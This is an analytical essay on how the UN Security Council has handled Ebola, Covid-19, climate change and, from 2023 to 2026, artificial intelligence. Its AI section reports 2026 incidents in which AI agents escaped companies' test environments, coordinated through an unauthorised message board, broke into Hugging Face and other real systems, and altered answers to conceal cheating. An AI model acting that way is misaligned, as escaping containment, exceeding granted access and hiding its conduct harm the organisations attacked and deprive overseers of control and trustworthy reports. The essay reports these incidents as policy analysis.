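Guinea reported its Ebola outbreak to the World Health Organization (WHO) in March 2014, and the disease soon spread to Liberia and Sierra Leone. When the Council met on 18 September, the WHO's director-general, Margaret Chan, told members that more than 5,500 people had caught the disease and far more than 2,500 had died. She called these figures vast underestimates. Akst's *Ebola Outbreak Threatens World Security* gives the WHO's death toll at the time as more than 2,600.

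Ebola cases were doubling every three weeks. David Nabarro, who coordinated the UN's work on Ebola, said the response had to become 20 times larger to get ahead of the disease. Jackson Niamah, who led a treatment centre in Monrovia, Liberia, said it was turning patients away because it had no beds, and that they were dying at the front door. The United Nations' *With Spread of Ebola Outpacing Response, Security Council Adopts Resolution 2177 (2014)* (2014) contains these accounts and the text of the resolution.

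All 15 members voted in favour. The final list published by the UN Security Council (2014) has 134 co-sponsors, which The Global Observatory called a record. They included China, Russia and the three worst-affected countries. Brazil, Egypt and South Africa also co-sponsored the Ebola resolution, but not the climate draft seven years later.

In the preamble, the Council said the outbreak was already undermining the stability of the worst-affected countries and, "unless contained", might lead to more civil unrest, social tension and a worsening security climate. It determined that the "unprecedented extent of the Ebola outbreak in Africa" constituted a threat. This wording limits the finding to one continent and to an outbreak of exceptional size.

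Two of the three countries had recently been at war. Sierra Leone's civil war ended in 2002 and Liberia's in 2003, and UN peacekeepers were still in Liberia. Three days before the Ebola vote, the Council had postponed plans to shrink that force. Liberia's foreign minister, Augustine Ngafuan, said the disease had distracted the government from finding work for young people, some of them former fighters. Phelan, Gostin and Lucey had also argued in *A United Nations Security Council Resolution is Essential to Preventing the Threat* (2014) that countries recovering from conflict were especially vulnerable to instability. At a later meeting, Russia said that further spread could reignite "dormant conflicts". Members could therefore connect the epidemic to a danger they already knew without accepting a general theory about disease and war.

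The affected governments also wanted help. On 29 August the presidents of Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone had written to the Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, to ask for a coordinated international response, and their foreign ministers came to the meeting. Their requests made it hard to object that the Council was interfering in domestic affairs.

The Council mostly asked for aid. It called on governments to provide field hospitals, staff, laboratories and airlift, and to lift travel and border restrictions that isolated the affected countries, and it urged them to follow the WHO's recommendations. It "decided" only to remain seized of the matter, the same standard closing line as in the 2021 climate draft. No permanent member had to do anything it opposed. The United States had already announced that it would send 3,000 troops, Russia had sent a specialist team to Guinea, and China was sending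 supplies and experts.

María Cristina Perceval of Argentina did raise the complaint about encroachment, and wanted the General Assembly to take responsibility for the emergency health mission that Ban proposed. Colombia's representative went further and denied that the outbreak threatened international peace "in general", even though his country had co-sponsored the resolution. Wilson notes in *Collective Security, ‘Threats to the Peace’, and the Ebola Outbreak* that very few other governments expressed such doubts.

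A division of labour helped to contain the dispute, because Council members could support a finding about security without taking over the medical response. The Council recognised the WHO's "central role", and the next day the General Assembly adopted its own resolution asking Ban to set up the mission.

The resolution's effect is hard to judge. American troops would have gone to West Africa without it, and two months after it passed, *Ebola, WHO, and the United Nations* (Burci and Quirin, 2014) found that governments were following the WHO's advice against general border closures unevenly. By mid-January 2015 the WHO had recorded 21,724 cases and 8,641 deaths.

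### Covid-19 and the months of delay

The WHO described Covid-19 as a pandemic on 11 March 2020. António Guterres, who had succeeded Ban as Secretary-General, called for a global ceasefire on 23 March, and the General Assembly adopted a resolution on the pandemic on 2 April. The Council did not adopt one until 1 July. By then Covid-19 had killed about half a million people, roughly 200 times as many as Ebola had when the Council met about it in 2014.

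The main obstacle was a dispute between the United States and China. The Trump administration blamed China for the pandemic and accused the WHO of helping to cover it up. China wanted a text that endorsed the WHO, which the Trump administration would not accept. *The Security Council and COVID-19* (Villarreal, 2021) describes how these accusations entered the Council's discussions.

France and Tunisia, which drafted the resolution, eventually left the WHO out but cited the Assembly's April resolution, which acknowledges the WHO's "crucial role". This indirect reference probably made the compromise easier. In Pobjie's view, the delay greatly reduced the resolution's practical and symbolic effect.

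The UN Security Council's *Letter dated 1 July 2020 from the President of the Security Council* (2020) contains the final text. The drafters seem to have adapted the key sentence from the Ebola resolution, since both refer to the "unprecedented extent" of a disease. But they replaced "Determining" with "Considering" and wrote that Covid-19 was "likely to endanger" peace and security, the weaker wording of Chapter VI.

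Pobjie suggests that tension among the permanent members limited what they could agree on. Another reason may be that none of them had much to gain from a finding about Covid-19, which would have covered epidemics inside their own borders, whereas the Ebola finding concerned events in Africa.

The operative part was firmer than that of the Ebola resolution. The Council demanded a "general and immediate cessation of hostilities" in all the conflicts on its agenda. It also called on the parties to every armed conflict to pause fighting for at least 90 days so that aid could get through, with an exception for operations against Islamic State, al-Qaeda and other listed terrorist groups. These measures were directed at armies and rebel groups, which the Council has given orders to throughout its history, rather than at the virus itself.

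Lawyers disagree about whether the demand was binding. *Security Council Resolution 2532 (2020) on COVID-19*, published by ESIL Reflections, treats the text as a recommendation under Chapter VI. Pobjie thinks the demand may have been binding under Article 24, which gives the Council its general responsibility for peace, but calls the matter unclear. The Council set no penalty for ignoring the demand. Villarreal mentions later ceasefires in Libya and between Armenia and Azerbaijan, though those two countries had gone to war in September, before the 90 days were up.

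### How lawyers read the Ebola finding

Several lawyers treat the 2014 finding as a determination under Article 39. Murphy (2020), in *COVID-19 and the UN Security Council*, says it activated the Council's most powerful tool. Wilson argues that Article 39 requires neither an armed attack nor a dispute between parties, so it can cover a "naturally occurring phenomenon" that endangers people. On this reading, the Ebola resolution is direct evidence that a threat to the peace need not be caused by humans.

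Pobjie disagrees. The Council called Ebola a threat to "international peace and security", which Pobjie treats as a separate legal category from the "threat to the peace" in Article 39. If Pobjie is right, the resolution falls under the Council's general responsibility in Article 24, and the Council has still never made an Article 39 determination about a disease.

The argument is hard to reconcile with the Council's practice. As Pobjie acknowledges, the Council used the longer phrase for Somalia in 1992 and Rwanda in 1994 and still took Chapter VII measures. Article 39 also uses the verb "determine". The more natural reading is that the Council made the determination and then chose not to use the powers that came with it. Pobjie's distinction could still be useful to diplomats, because a government that fears sanctions might accept the longer phrase if it believed that the phrase did not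 allow measures under Chapter VII.

Burci and Quirin, who both worked in the WHO's legal office, write that the finding "points to Chapter VII", but they do not think it had much legal effect. They note that it appears only in the preamble and that no enforcement followed. They also doubt that enforcement would have helped much, since it could not be directed at particular "targets".

Wilson points out that sanctions are meant to pressure whoever is responsible for a threat into changing their behaviour, and that military force also needs an identifiable target. Nobody was responsible for Ebola in that sense. Wilson accepts that the Council could order travel restrictions as a public health measure to contain a disease. In 2014, however, it asked governments to lift such restrictions, and the request was not binding.

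Pavone argues in *Infectious Diseases as a New Threat to International Peace and Security* that the Council's Ebola resolution only recommended measures, under the Chapter VII article on provisional steps. In Pavone's view, the resolution won money and attention for the fight against Ebola but was less revolutionary than many scholars believed. Elsewhere, Pavone observes that the Council was more concerned with the disease's political consequences, such as riots and the collapse of fragile institutions, than with the health of the people who had it.

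The determination names the outbreak as the threat, but the sentence before it explains why by referring to unrest and instability. The resolution is therefore good authority that a threat can exist without a culprit, but much weaker authority that large-scale death or damage is enough when there is no clear route to violence.

### What climate change lacked

Villarreal distinguishes diseases that the Council treats as threats in themselves from diseases that concern it because they spread in places already affected by conflict. When Ebola broke out in a war zone in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018, the Council recalled its existing finding that the situation in that country was a threat, and made no new finding about the virus. The climate clauses on Lake Chad and South Sudan take the same approach. The Pacific islands wanted the Council to recognise climate change as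 a threat in itself, as it has done for only one disease outbreak, Ebola in West Africa.

The Ebola case shows that the Council can find a threat without a culprit, which rules out the simplest explanation for their failure. Having nobody to blame may even have helped. Sierra Leone's foreign minister, Samura Kamara, told the Council that Ebola "was not the making of any of our countries", and members had no reason to argue about who was responsible. They did argue about Covid-19 once the United States blamed China. Climate change also leaves the Council without an enemy to coerce, but many governments can be blamed for it, including those of all five permanent members.

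The island states met some of the conditions that had made agreement on Ebola possible. They were identifiable places, their governments had asked the Council to recognize the threat, and Marcus Stephen of Nauru had not requested enforcement measures in 2011. But most of them had no recent war that rising seas might restart, and the seas were rising over decades. The Ebola finding also relied partly on a forecast, since the Council said only that the disease "may" lead to more unrest, but members could have checked that forecast within months, and thousands of people had already died. Mahamat Zene Cherif of Chad told the 2014 meeting that Ebola had added to the effects of climate change and terrorism in Africa, but the Council's finding covered only the outbreak.

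The Ebola outbreak met all of these conditions at once, so that single determination cannot show which of them were necessary. Modest measures were not enough to secure adoption of the 2021 climate draft. It imposed no duties on any great power, but Russia still vetoed it, partly because of what its sponsors might ask for next.

The Ebola resolution carried less of that risk because the emergency was likely to end. The Council noted that known health measures could contain the outbreak, and the WHO declared Liberia free of the disease on 9 May 2015. A finding that climate change threatened the peace would have had no foreseeable end, and the burden of the main remedy, cutting emissions, would have fallen heavily on countries with a veto.

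## Artificial intelligence before the Council, 2023 to 2026

Governments have so far handled artificial intelligence in the Council much as Britain handled climate change in 2007, by holding discussions without asking members to agree on a text. The main events between July 2023 and November 2026 were five formal meetings, an informal dialogue and a statement by four members. None led the Council to adopt a resolution or a presidential statement on AI, so the Council has not agreed on even a hedged sentence like the one about climate change in 2011.

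| Date | Form | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Formal meeting called by the United Kingdom | Opportunities and risks of AI for peace and security |
| 19 December 2024 | Formal meeting called by the United States | AI |
| 24 September 2025 | Open debate called by South Korea | AI |
| 31 December 2025 | Statement by Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece | AI and international peace and security |
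| 2 September 2026 | Informal interactive dialogue | Practical uses of AI in preventing and resolving conflict |
| 23 September 2026 | Ministerial briefing called by France | Safety of the most capable AI systems |
| 24 November 2026 | Open debate | Resolving conflicts in an era of rapid technological change |

AI can also enter Council texts on other subjects. On 11 September 2026, 25 years after the 9/11 attacks, members met on counter-terrorism and expected to adopt their first presidential statement on terrorism in five years. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) mentioned tense talks over references to specific groups and the language on new technology. A passage about militants using AI would work like the climate clauses on Lake Chad. It would only describe how AI worsens terrorism, which the Council already treats as a threat.

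### The first three meetings

Britain was the first to raise AI in the Council, as it had been with climate change. It held the presidency in July 2023, and its foreign secretary, James Cleverly, chaired the meeting and said that AI would "fundamentally alter every aspect of human life". According to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*, China did not want AI to become a "runaway horse", and the United States worried that it might be used for censorship and repression.

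In 2007 the Council had listed the climate debate only as a letter from the British ambassador. The transcript in Digital Watch's *UNSC meeting* shows that this time members adopted an agenda with artificial intelligence in the title, under the heading "Maintenance of international peace and security". The Council uses that heading for many general subjects, so it does not imply that AI is a threat.

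In December 2023, Albania and the United Arab Emirates held an informal Arria-formula meeting on AI, hate speech and disinformation, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). The United States called the second formal meeting on AI a year later, in the last weeks of Joe Biden's presidency. The official record, the United Nations' *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2024), gives its subject as "Artificial intelligence". By then two permanent members had brought AI to the Council themselves, including the United States, home to the leading AI companies.

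South Korea called the third meeting for 24 September 2025, while heads of government were in New York for the General Assembly. South Korean President Lee Jae Myung chaired it. Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists the briefers as Secretary-General António Guterres and two computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Yejin Choi of Stanford University. In its concept paper, which the United Nations transcript cites, South Korea asked what role the Council itself might play.

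Bengio said AI could surpass people at most cognitive tasks within five to ten years, and that scientists did not yet know how to build systems that would reliably follow instructions and do no harm. He listed loss of control, malicious use and the concentration of power among the risks. Choi was more worried that a handful of companies in a few countries built the most advanced models, and wanted research into smaller models that others could afford. Guterres asked for a binding treaty by 2026 to ban weapons that select and attack targets without human control.

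Many of the governments that spoke were concerned about weapons or unequal access. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, argued that AI lowers the threshold for using force and leaves less time for diplomacy, and cited the autonomous munitions used in his country's recent conflict with India. Ahmed Attaf of Algeria pointed out that Africa has 18 per cent of the world's people but 1 per cent of its capacity to store and process data. Sierra Leone and Panama, both elected members of the Council, called for international rules. Only Poland's president, Karol Nawrocki, seems to have proposed that the Council lead in writing them, and he meant rules for armed conflict.

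The United States had changed its position with the change of administration. Its representative now said it would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI, and named "climate catastrophism and so-called 'existential risks'" among the dangers to progress. The United Nations' summary of these speeches, *'Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It', Cautions Secretary-General*, records no vote and no agreed text.

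### A statement by four members

Slovenia issued a joint statement on AI with France, Denmark and Greece on 31 December 2025, the last day of Slovenia's two-year term on the Council. The four governments recalled the Council's "primary responsibility" for peace and security, promised to "remain seized of the implications of AI to this mandate", and said that states must use AI in line with international law. "Remain seized" is the Council's standard closing phrase, but here it expressed only the intentions of these four governments.

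The signatories also called AI an "enabler" of cyber and information threats, which is close to calling it a threat multiplier. This was probably the easiest claim to agree on, but Britain and South Korea, which had both called meetings on AI, did not sign.

The statement takes no position on how the world should govern AI. *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*, from the Stimson Center, an American research institute, attributes the careful language to disagreement among UN members over whether the Council should have any part in AI governance. The Stimson Center thinks the four allowed interested members to keep following the subject without the fight over jurisdiction that a presidential statement would have required.

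On 2 September 2026 the Council held an informal interactive dialogue on practical uses of AI in preventing and resolving conflicts, according to *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict*, a paper from New York University's Center on International Cooperation. The subject was less contentious than before, and the setting less formal. Three weeks later the Council discussed actions that AI systems had taken without being asked.

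### The incidents of 2026

During 2026 AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, repeatedly escaped companies' test environments. In July agents built by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, escaped during an internal evaluation. They coordinated through an unauthorised message board and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). OpenAI also confirmed that its agents had taken part in a May incident involving RubyGems, which distributes shared software. Anthropic, a competitor, reported four cases in which its Claude models had reached other organisations' real systems during similar tests.

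The General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025, and the panel published an account of the July break-in as the Assembly's 2026 session opened. Guterres had just named runaway AI as one of three existential threats, alongside the climate crisis and deepening inequality. In the speeches that followed, 128 of 194 speakers mentioned AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The paper also reports that on the day of the Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

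The sponsors of the first climate debate had relied heavily on forecasts, while France could cite events from the previous few months. But these events were intrusions into computer systems, mostly during companies' own tests, and were quite different from the armed conflicts that fill the Council's agenda.

### The meeting of 23 September 2026

France held the presidency in September, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired the meeting. According to Security Council Report, which Stanciuc cites, this was the Council's first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Speakers at previous meetings had mostly treated AI as a tool that people might misuse in war, propaganda or repression. This meeting was about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the possibility that people would no longer be able to direct, correct or stop them.

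Bengio returned, now as co-chair of the UN's scientific panel, and told ambassadors that the agents had escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to conceal cheating. "They took actions that would be crimes if committed by a human," he said. He acknowledged that many people suspected the companies' warnings were a marketing stunt, but said independent experts had validated the evidence. He said the companies admitted that their products posed catastrophic risks but had "no convincing technical solutions".

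Bengio's words came closer to Article 39 than anything in the Council's own texts on climate. He called the dangers "real and imminent", and Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) quotes him telling members that the Council "faces an unprecedented threat". In 2011 the Council had placed the dangers of climate change "in the long run". But Bengio spoke as an invited expert. Ban Ki-moon, who had more authority in the Council than any scientist, called climate change a threat to international peace and security in 2011, and the Council still made no determination.

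Two of the companies' chief executives agreed with much of this. Sam Altman of OpenAI said, "We could lose control of the future to AI." Dario Amodei of Anthropic, speaking by video, said that poorly managed AI "could be a risk to humanity as a whole". ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) quotes both men and reports that they wanted countries to set safeguards through the Council. Industries rarely ask the Council for this, and no oil company chief had done so in the climate debates described above.

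Altman and Amodei differed with Bengio over whether companies could slow down by themselves. Bengio said the race between them was "not a law of nature" but the result of their own choices. Altman did not really dispute that, but he denied that OpenAI was trapped in a race and said it had slowed down alone before and would do so again. Amodei promised to slow down as much as safety required but argued that the problem was bigger than any one company. Members had some reason for doubt. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reported that both companies had released new models within about a week of calling for a slower pace.

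The third executive, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, spoke in less alarming terms, even though the agents had attacked his company. He warned against using science-fiction imagery and describing AI as if it were human. He thought the biggest danger was an "asymmetry of powerful AI" between attackers and defenders, and between a few companies or countries and everyone else. He proposed more open-source AI to spread capabilities more widely. This conflicts somewhat with Amodei's concern about biological weapons, because wider access to powerful models could also help people who want to build such weapons.

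On practical measures the four were closer together. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) sets out what each proposed:

- Bengio wanted a common definition of an AI incident, a shared system for reporting incidents, and agreements to promote AI that is safe by design.
- Altman wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, fast incident reports, and secure channels through which governments and operators of critical infrastructure could share warnings.
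- Amodei wanted narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also asked for ways to verify what a model can do and whether states keep their commitments, and for governments to notify each other of incidents that matter for global security.
- Delangue wanted companies to have to publish full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did.

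All four asked for better information about incidents, similar to the data and analysis that Ireland and Niger requested in their 2021 climate draft. The Council could encourage this in an ordinary resolution. Nobody in Xinhua's account asked for a determination of a threat to the peace or for measures under Chapter VII. Bengio came closest to asking for compulsion when he also called for licensing of frontier AI, but governments can license companies under their own laws.

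### France's case for a Council role

France argued that AI makes "dual-use" expertise, meaning knowledge with both peaceful and harmful applications, easier to obtain in the cyber, biological and chemical fields. The Center on International Cooperation presents this as the reason the subject would fall within the Council's purview. The argument is a sensible place to start because the Council's members declared in 1992 that the spread of weapons of mass destruction "constitutes a threat to international peace and security", in the same document that left ecological dangers to other bodies. The Council would therefore need no new theory to address AI that helps someone make such a weapon.

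But the argument fits misuse better than loss of control. In the dual-use case, a person deliberately uses AI to do harm. No such person directed OpenAI's agents when they broke into Hugging Face, and the meeting was new because it addressed the risk of a system escaping its developers' control. France could reply that an uncontrolled agent might cause the same cyberattack or release the same pathogen, with similar effects on security. That reply relies on analogy, and a sceptical government could accept the argument about weapons but reject its extension to loss of control.

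Barrot himself spoke more broadly, comparing the moment to the dawn of the atomic age and saying that "the international community must now regulate AI". *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (Shang and Tan, 2026) reports that he said AI's capabilities should grow no faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks, and that he urged states to write rules together within the UN. He was asking for a worldwide system of governance, which goes well beyond what the Council's jurisdiction over weapons would support, and he did not say that the Council should run it.

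### Where the other permanent members stand

The day before the meeting, President Donald Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI. He also called AI oversight a "globalist scheme" (Roytburg, 2026). In the Council, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and that worries about control were no reason to pause development or constrain it with new global structures. He said the United States wanted its allies and partners to share in the benefits of AI.

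Kratsios spoke of dialogue "in this forum and in others", so he was not refusing to discuss AI in the Council. The United States also accepts some agreements on AI risk. The Center on International Cooperation lists a narrow deal with China on AI incidents among that week's developments. The two governments control the terms of a bilateral deal, whereas other states could later cite Council wording on AI against the United States.

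China's ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI and called for an early global framework with broad support. He said that AI should not become a game for rich countries and rich people, and that developing countries needed a larger voice, according to Xinhua's full account of his speech, *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026). He asked states to improve their regulation and emergency response, to act against terrorists and criminals who misuse AI, and to leave the final decision in military uses to humans. He also advertised the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Shanghai-based intergovernmental body that China had promoted.

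Much of Fu's speech was about the United States, though he did not name it. He defended every country's right to choose its own AI suppliers, objected to exclusive technology blocs that force others to take sides, and accused unnamed powers of seeking "digital hegemony". The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) contrasts the two governments, noting that China does not oppose international oversight within a UN framework. That framework need not include the Security Council, and Fu assigned the Council no particular task. But Xinhua's account records no objection from him to the Council discussing AI. In 2007, by contrast, Liu Zhenmin, speaking for China, said the Council lacked the professional competence to handle climate change.

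Britain's position was closest to France's. Its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said of the company heads, "We cannot ignore them because they are right." He wanted governments to make sure that AI is safe, companies are transparent and countries can prevent accidents, and he argued that people would get the full benefits of AI only once regulation was in place. But he planned to pursue a single set of global standards through the G20, a group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham had announced the same plan at the UN, along with an AI defence partnership with the United States, according to *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026). The G20 includes all five permanent members of the Security Council, but they have no veto there because it does not pass resolutions. It also excludes most UN members, so the complaint that a small club is making rules for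 everyone would apply to it too.

Russia sent its deputy ambassador, Alexander Repkin, who said that Africa, Asia and Latin America have too few seats on the Council, so it would hardly hear the Global South. He also saw a high risk that its Western members would impose a self-interested approach to protect their lead in AI. The Russian legal news agency RAPSI reports his statement at length in *Запад принял узкокорыстный подход к ИИ в ущерб инклюзивности* (2026). The Group of 77 and Qatar had said similar things about climate change in 2007, but on their own behalf.

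Repkin wanted specialised forums to lead. For AI-enabled cyberattacks he named the UN's new Global Mechanism on information security, and for military uses a group of government experts in Geneva that works on autonomous weapons. Earlier in September that group had agreed by consensus on a report containing a working definition of such weapons and some shared understandings about human control. He offered this as proof that specialised forums work. His argument has since been weakened, because in November about 100 countries pressed in Geneva for negotiations on a binding treaty on autonomous weapons and failed to get them.

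Repkin's division of labour also gives no forum the job of deciding how a company should keep control of a general-purpose model. A forum on cyberattacks could discuss the break-in at Hugging Face as a cyberattack, and the Geneva experts can discuss weapons. Repkin did not suggest giving that job to an international body. He said states should decide at national level what human control requires, and his examples, such as limits on the types of target, the area and the duration of use, mostly suit weapons.

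He called it counterproductive to consider only the risks of AI, as he said France had done in its concept note. But he said Russia had no objection in principle to multilateral talks on AI and its consequences for peace and security, provided they were inclusive, based on consensus and conducted between states. The last condition may have been a response to a meeting where three of the four briefers ran companies. The demand for consensus matters more, because it would let any participating government block an outcome.

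### The Assembly vote and the debate of November 2026

In November 2026 the General Assembly's Second Committee, where all UN members discuss economic and financial questions, approved a Russian draft resolution on governing AI by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) names Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-authors. The draft has 13 points, one of which would have states respect human rights throughout the life of an AI system. It does not cover military uses. The full Assembly was due to consider it in December.

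Dmitry Chumakov, another Russian deputy ambassador, said the resolution had the support of countries that wanted a digital future not dictated by a few states and corporations. He accused Western governments of trying to obstruct it. The vote was a modest success at best, since fewer than half of the 178 participating states voted yes, whereas the Assembly had adopted the Pacific islands' climate resolution in 2009 without a vote. While the islands had used the Assembly to steer their issue towards the Security Council, Russia chose a committee on economic questions and excluded military AI, which suits its view that the Council should not lead on AI.

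The Council returned to the subject on 24 November, in an open debate on resolving conflicts at a time of rapid technological change. The debate was broader than France's meeting and focused less on frontier AI. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that Guterres named three dangers to peace. First, armies were using AI to choose targets, and some might connect it to the command of nuclear weapons. Second, false information made by AI was damaging politics, and parties could not agree on peace unless they agreed on what was real. Third, commercial and geopolitical rivalry was driving an uncontrolled AI race, in which demand for minerals, energy and water was already raising tensions.

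The three did not include systems escaping human control, the subject of the September meeting. Guterres treated frontier AI mainly as a matter of governance. He asked for common baselines, common methods of evaluating and verifying risks, and a multilateral framework with independent oversight. He also pointed to the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both of which the General Assembly had created. He said the Council had a "special duty" to make sure that competition over new technologies does not destabilise international peace. This division of work resembles the one for Ebola, when the World Health Organization led the medical response and the Council dealt with security. But the WHO already had staff and procedures in 2014, while the AI bodies were barely a year old.

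A few days earlier, on 18 November, the Council's new informal expert group on technology, peace and security had met for the first time, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). Like the climate group of 2020, it can keep a subject under discussion between debates but cannot adopt anything in the Council's name.

### The gap around Article 39

A Center on International Cooperation paper on the Council and AI, subtitled "Aware but Unwired", argues that members know about the risks and opportunities of AI but have not adapted the Council's machinery to deal with them. The Council has no regular access to technical experts, and it considers AI inconsistently when it deals with particular countries. It is difficult to establish who is responsible through existing mechanisms when AI is involved. The Council has also fallen behind the rest of the UN in using AI for its own work.

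The remaining gap is legal. The Center finds that the implications of AI for determining threats to the peace under Article 39 "remain underdeveloped". This understates the gap, since the Council has never determined that AI is a threat to the peace and has no agreed text on AI that could lead to such a determination. The Center attributes part of the difficulty to the Council's design. The Council was built to respond to identifiable actors and attributable conduct, but AI involves private companies and systems whose workings outsiders can hardly observe.

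The Center advises working through existing arrangements because the permanent members do not agree enough to create a dedicated body or a new agenda item. The Council could hold regular briefings, have its experts monitor violations that involve technology, and include AI in its analysis of particular countries. Supporters of climate action took a similar approach after 2011. The Center expects the least resistance to using AI in peace operations and conflict prevention. The Council had already recognised technology as a potential "force multiplier" for peacekeeping in 2021.

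The Center is more hopeful about the debates themselves. It argues that when states repeat ideas such as "meaningful human control" in the Council and the Assembly, they help to form customary international law, which grows out of what states do and what they believe the law requires. This argument has some support in the case of weapons, since China and Russia both endorsed some form of human control in September, although Russia wanted each state to decide what it means. There is much less evidence of a shared belief that frontier AI itself threatens the peace. Bengio came close to saying this and France argued for a Council role, but neither the United States nor Russia accepted that the Council should lead.

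The Center also recommends that the Council clarify how AI bears on determining a "threat to the peace." It is not obvious how members would do that in the abstract, since the Council has worked out the term's meaning case by case.

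## How far AI risk resembles climate risk

Since the Council decides case by case, a government that wants it to find that AI threatens the peace will have to say which earlier case AI resembles. Climate change is the obvious candidate. Both dangers are global, both come largely from ordinary commercial activity, and the Council can't end either by ordering an army to withdraw. But diplomats use "AI risk" to mean several different things, and how closely it resembles climate risk depends on which one they mean.

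In deliberate misuse, a person uses AI to do harm, for example by attacking a hospital's computers or designing a pathogen. In military use, armed forces rely on AI, for example to choose targets. Loss of control, the subject of France's meeting in September 2026, can happen without anyone intending harm. The categories overlap a little, since an escaped AI agent might carry out the same cyberattack as a criminal, but the Council would have to deal with different people in each case.

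### Every economy, or a few companies

Greenhouse gases come from almost everything an economy does. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, noted that most of them come from burning fossil fuels and about a quarter from farming, deforestation and other uses of land (United Nations, *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice*, 2025). Developed countries produced 57 per cent of the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industry between 1850 and 2019, and the least developed countries produced 0.4 per cent. The blame is therefore very uneven, but no country could remove the danger by itself. The court attributed the risk to the sum of all these activities over time, not to any particular one.

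Frontier AI has far fewer sources than greenhouse gases do. A handful of companies, mostly in the United States and China, train the most capable models, because few firms can afford the data centres full of specialised chips that training requires. Two of those companies' chief executives spoke to the Council in September 2026, and the Council could have heard from the rest as well, which would be impossible with the world's emitters.

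Downloadable models weaken this contrast. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers set by training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model, remove its safeguards and pass on copies, and the developer cannot recall them. Shutting down the developer would not remove those copies, just as closing a power plant does not remove the carbon dioxide it has already emitted. Downloadable models have tended to trail the best closed ones, but they improve too, so an ability that only a few companies control this year may be widely available before long. The claim that AI has few sources is therefore a claim about the newest models, and its supporters would have to keep checking that it still holds.

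Downloadable models spread the risk of misuse more than other AI risks, since more copies mean more possible attackers. Military use involves many armed forces, but each has a government that the Council can address. Loss of control has the fewest sources for now. The agents that broke out in 2026 belonged to leading developers that were testing them. If only a frontier model can escape human control in a dangerous way, few organisations can cause such an escape, although its effects could reach everyone.

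### Responsibility without an attacker

Climate change has no attacker, so for years it was hard to say what any single government had done wrong. In March 2023 the General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice what international law requires states to do to protect the climate, and what follows if they fail. 132 states co-sponsored the resolution, which passed without a vote. The question did not cover the Security Council's powers, and the court's advisory opinion does not bind states. Still, the opinion makes it harder to argue that no one is responsible for a diffuse harm.

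The judges relied mainly on every state's duty under customary law to prevent significant harm to the environment. They held that the duty covers the climate system even though many actors cause the harm. The duty requires due diligence, meaning that a state must take the measures within its power, so continued warming does not by itself put a state in breach. The wrongful act is therefore the government's failure to protect the climate from emissions, rather than the emissions themselves. The judges said this failure may include licensing fossil fuel exploration or subsidising fossil fuels.

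Some participants argued that governments could not be held responsible for what private companies emit. The judges replied that governments are responsible for failing to regulate those companies. They also held that an injured state may pursue any state that has committed a wrongful act without pursuing all the others, and that scientists can work out each country's total contribution. To get compensation, the injured state must show a "sufficiently direct and certain" link between the wrongful act and its losses. The judges conceded that this link is more tenuous than with local pollution but did not think it impossible to prove.

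The opinion came more than three years after Russia vetoed the climate draft. An earlier opinion would have helped Ireland and Niger explain whose conduct the Council might address, but it probably would not have changed Russia's vote. It could also have made other large emitters more nervous, because any Council finding about climate change would have followed a court's view that they may owe compensation.

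Among AI risks, only loss of control can be called agentless, and only in part. Misuse has an attacker, though investigators may struggle to identify them. Military use has a state or an armed group behind it, and the Council was built to deal with those. Loss of control is closer to a nuclear reactor accident than to climate change because, even if nobody intended the harm, a particular company built the system, chose to run it and decided how closely to monitor it.

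The court's reasoning about private companies would fit this situation well, but its duty of prevention concerns the environment, so extending it to AI would mean arguing by analogy. An older rule that the judges quoted may be more useful because it is not limited to pollution. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the court held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate other states' rights. After the incidents of 2026, a government whose companies test agents that can break into foreign systems would struggle to say that it did not know of the danger.

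### Who could receive a demand

The Council could address a developer directly. In its 2010 opinion on Kosovo, the International Court of Justice recognised that the Council can make demands of actors other than states, as it has long done with rebel groups. The Council has also put companies on sanctions lists, usually over arms or money for armed groups. An order to a software company to stop developing a product would be new, but a company, unlike a virus, has offices, bank accounts and directors that can be targeted. If the company refused, the Council would have no police or courts of its own to use against it.

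Even a demand that named the developer would therefore have to go through the state where the developer operates. That government can revoke a licence, seize chips or cut off the electricity. The Charter also requires it, unlike a company, to carry out the Council's decisions. The obstacle is political, because the main host states are permanent members and can veto a demand made of them.

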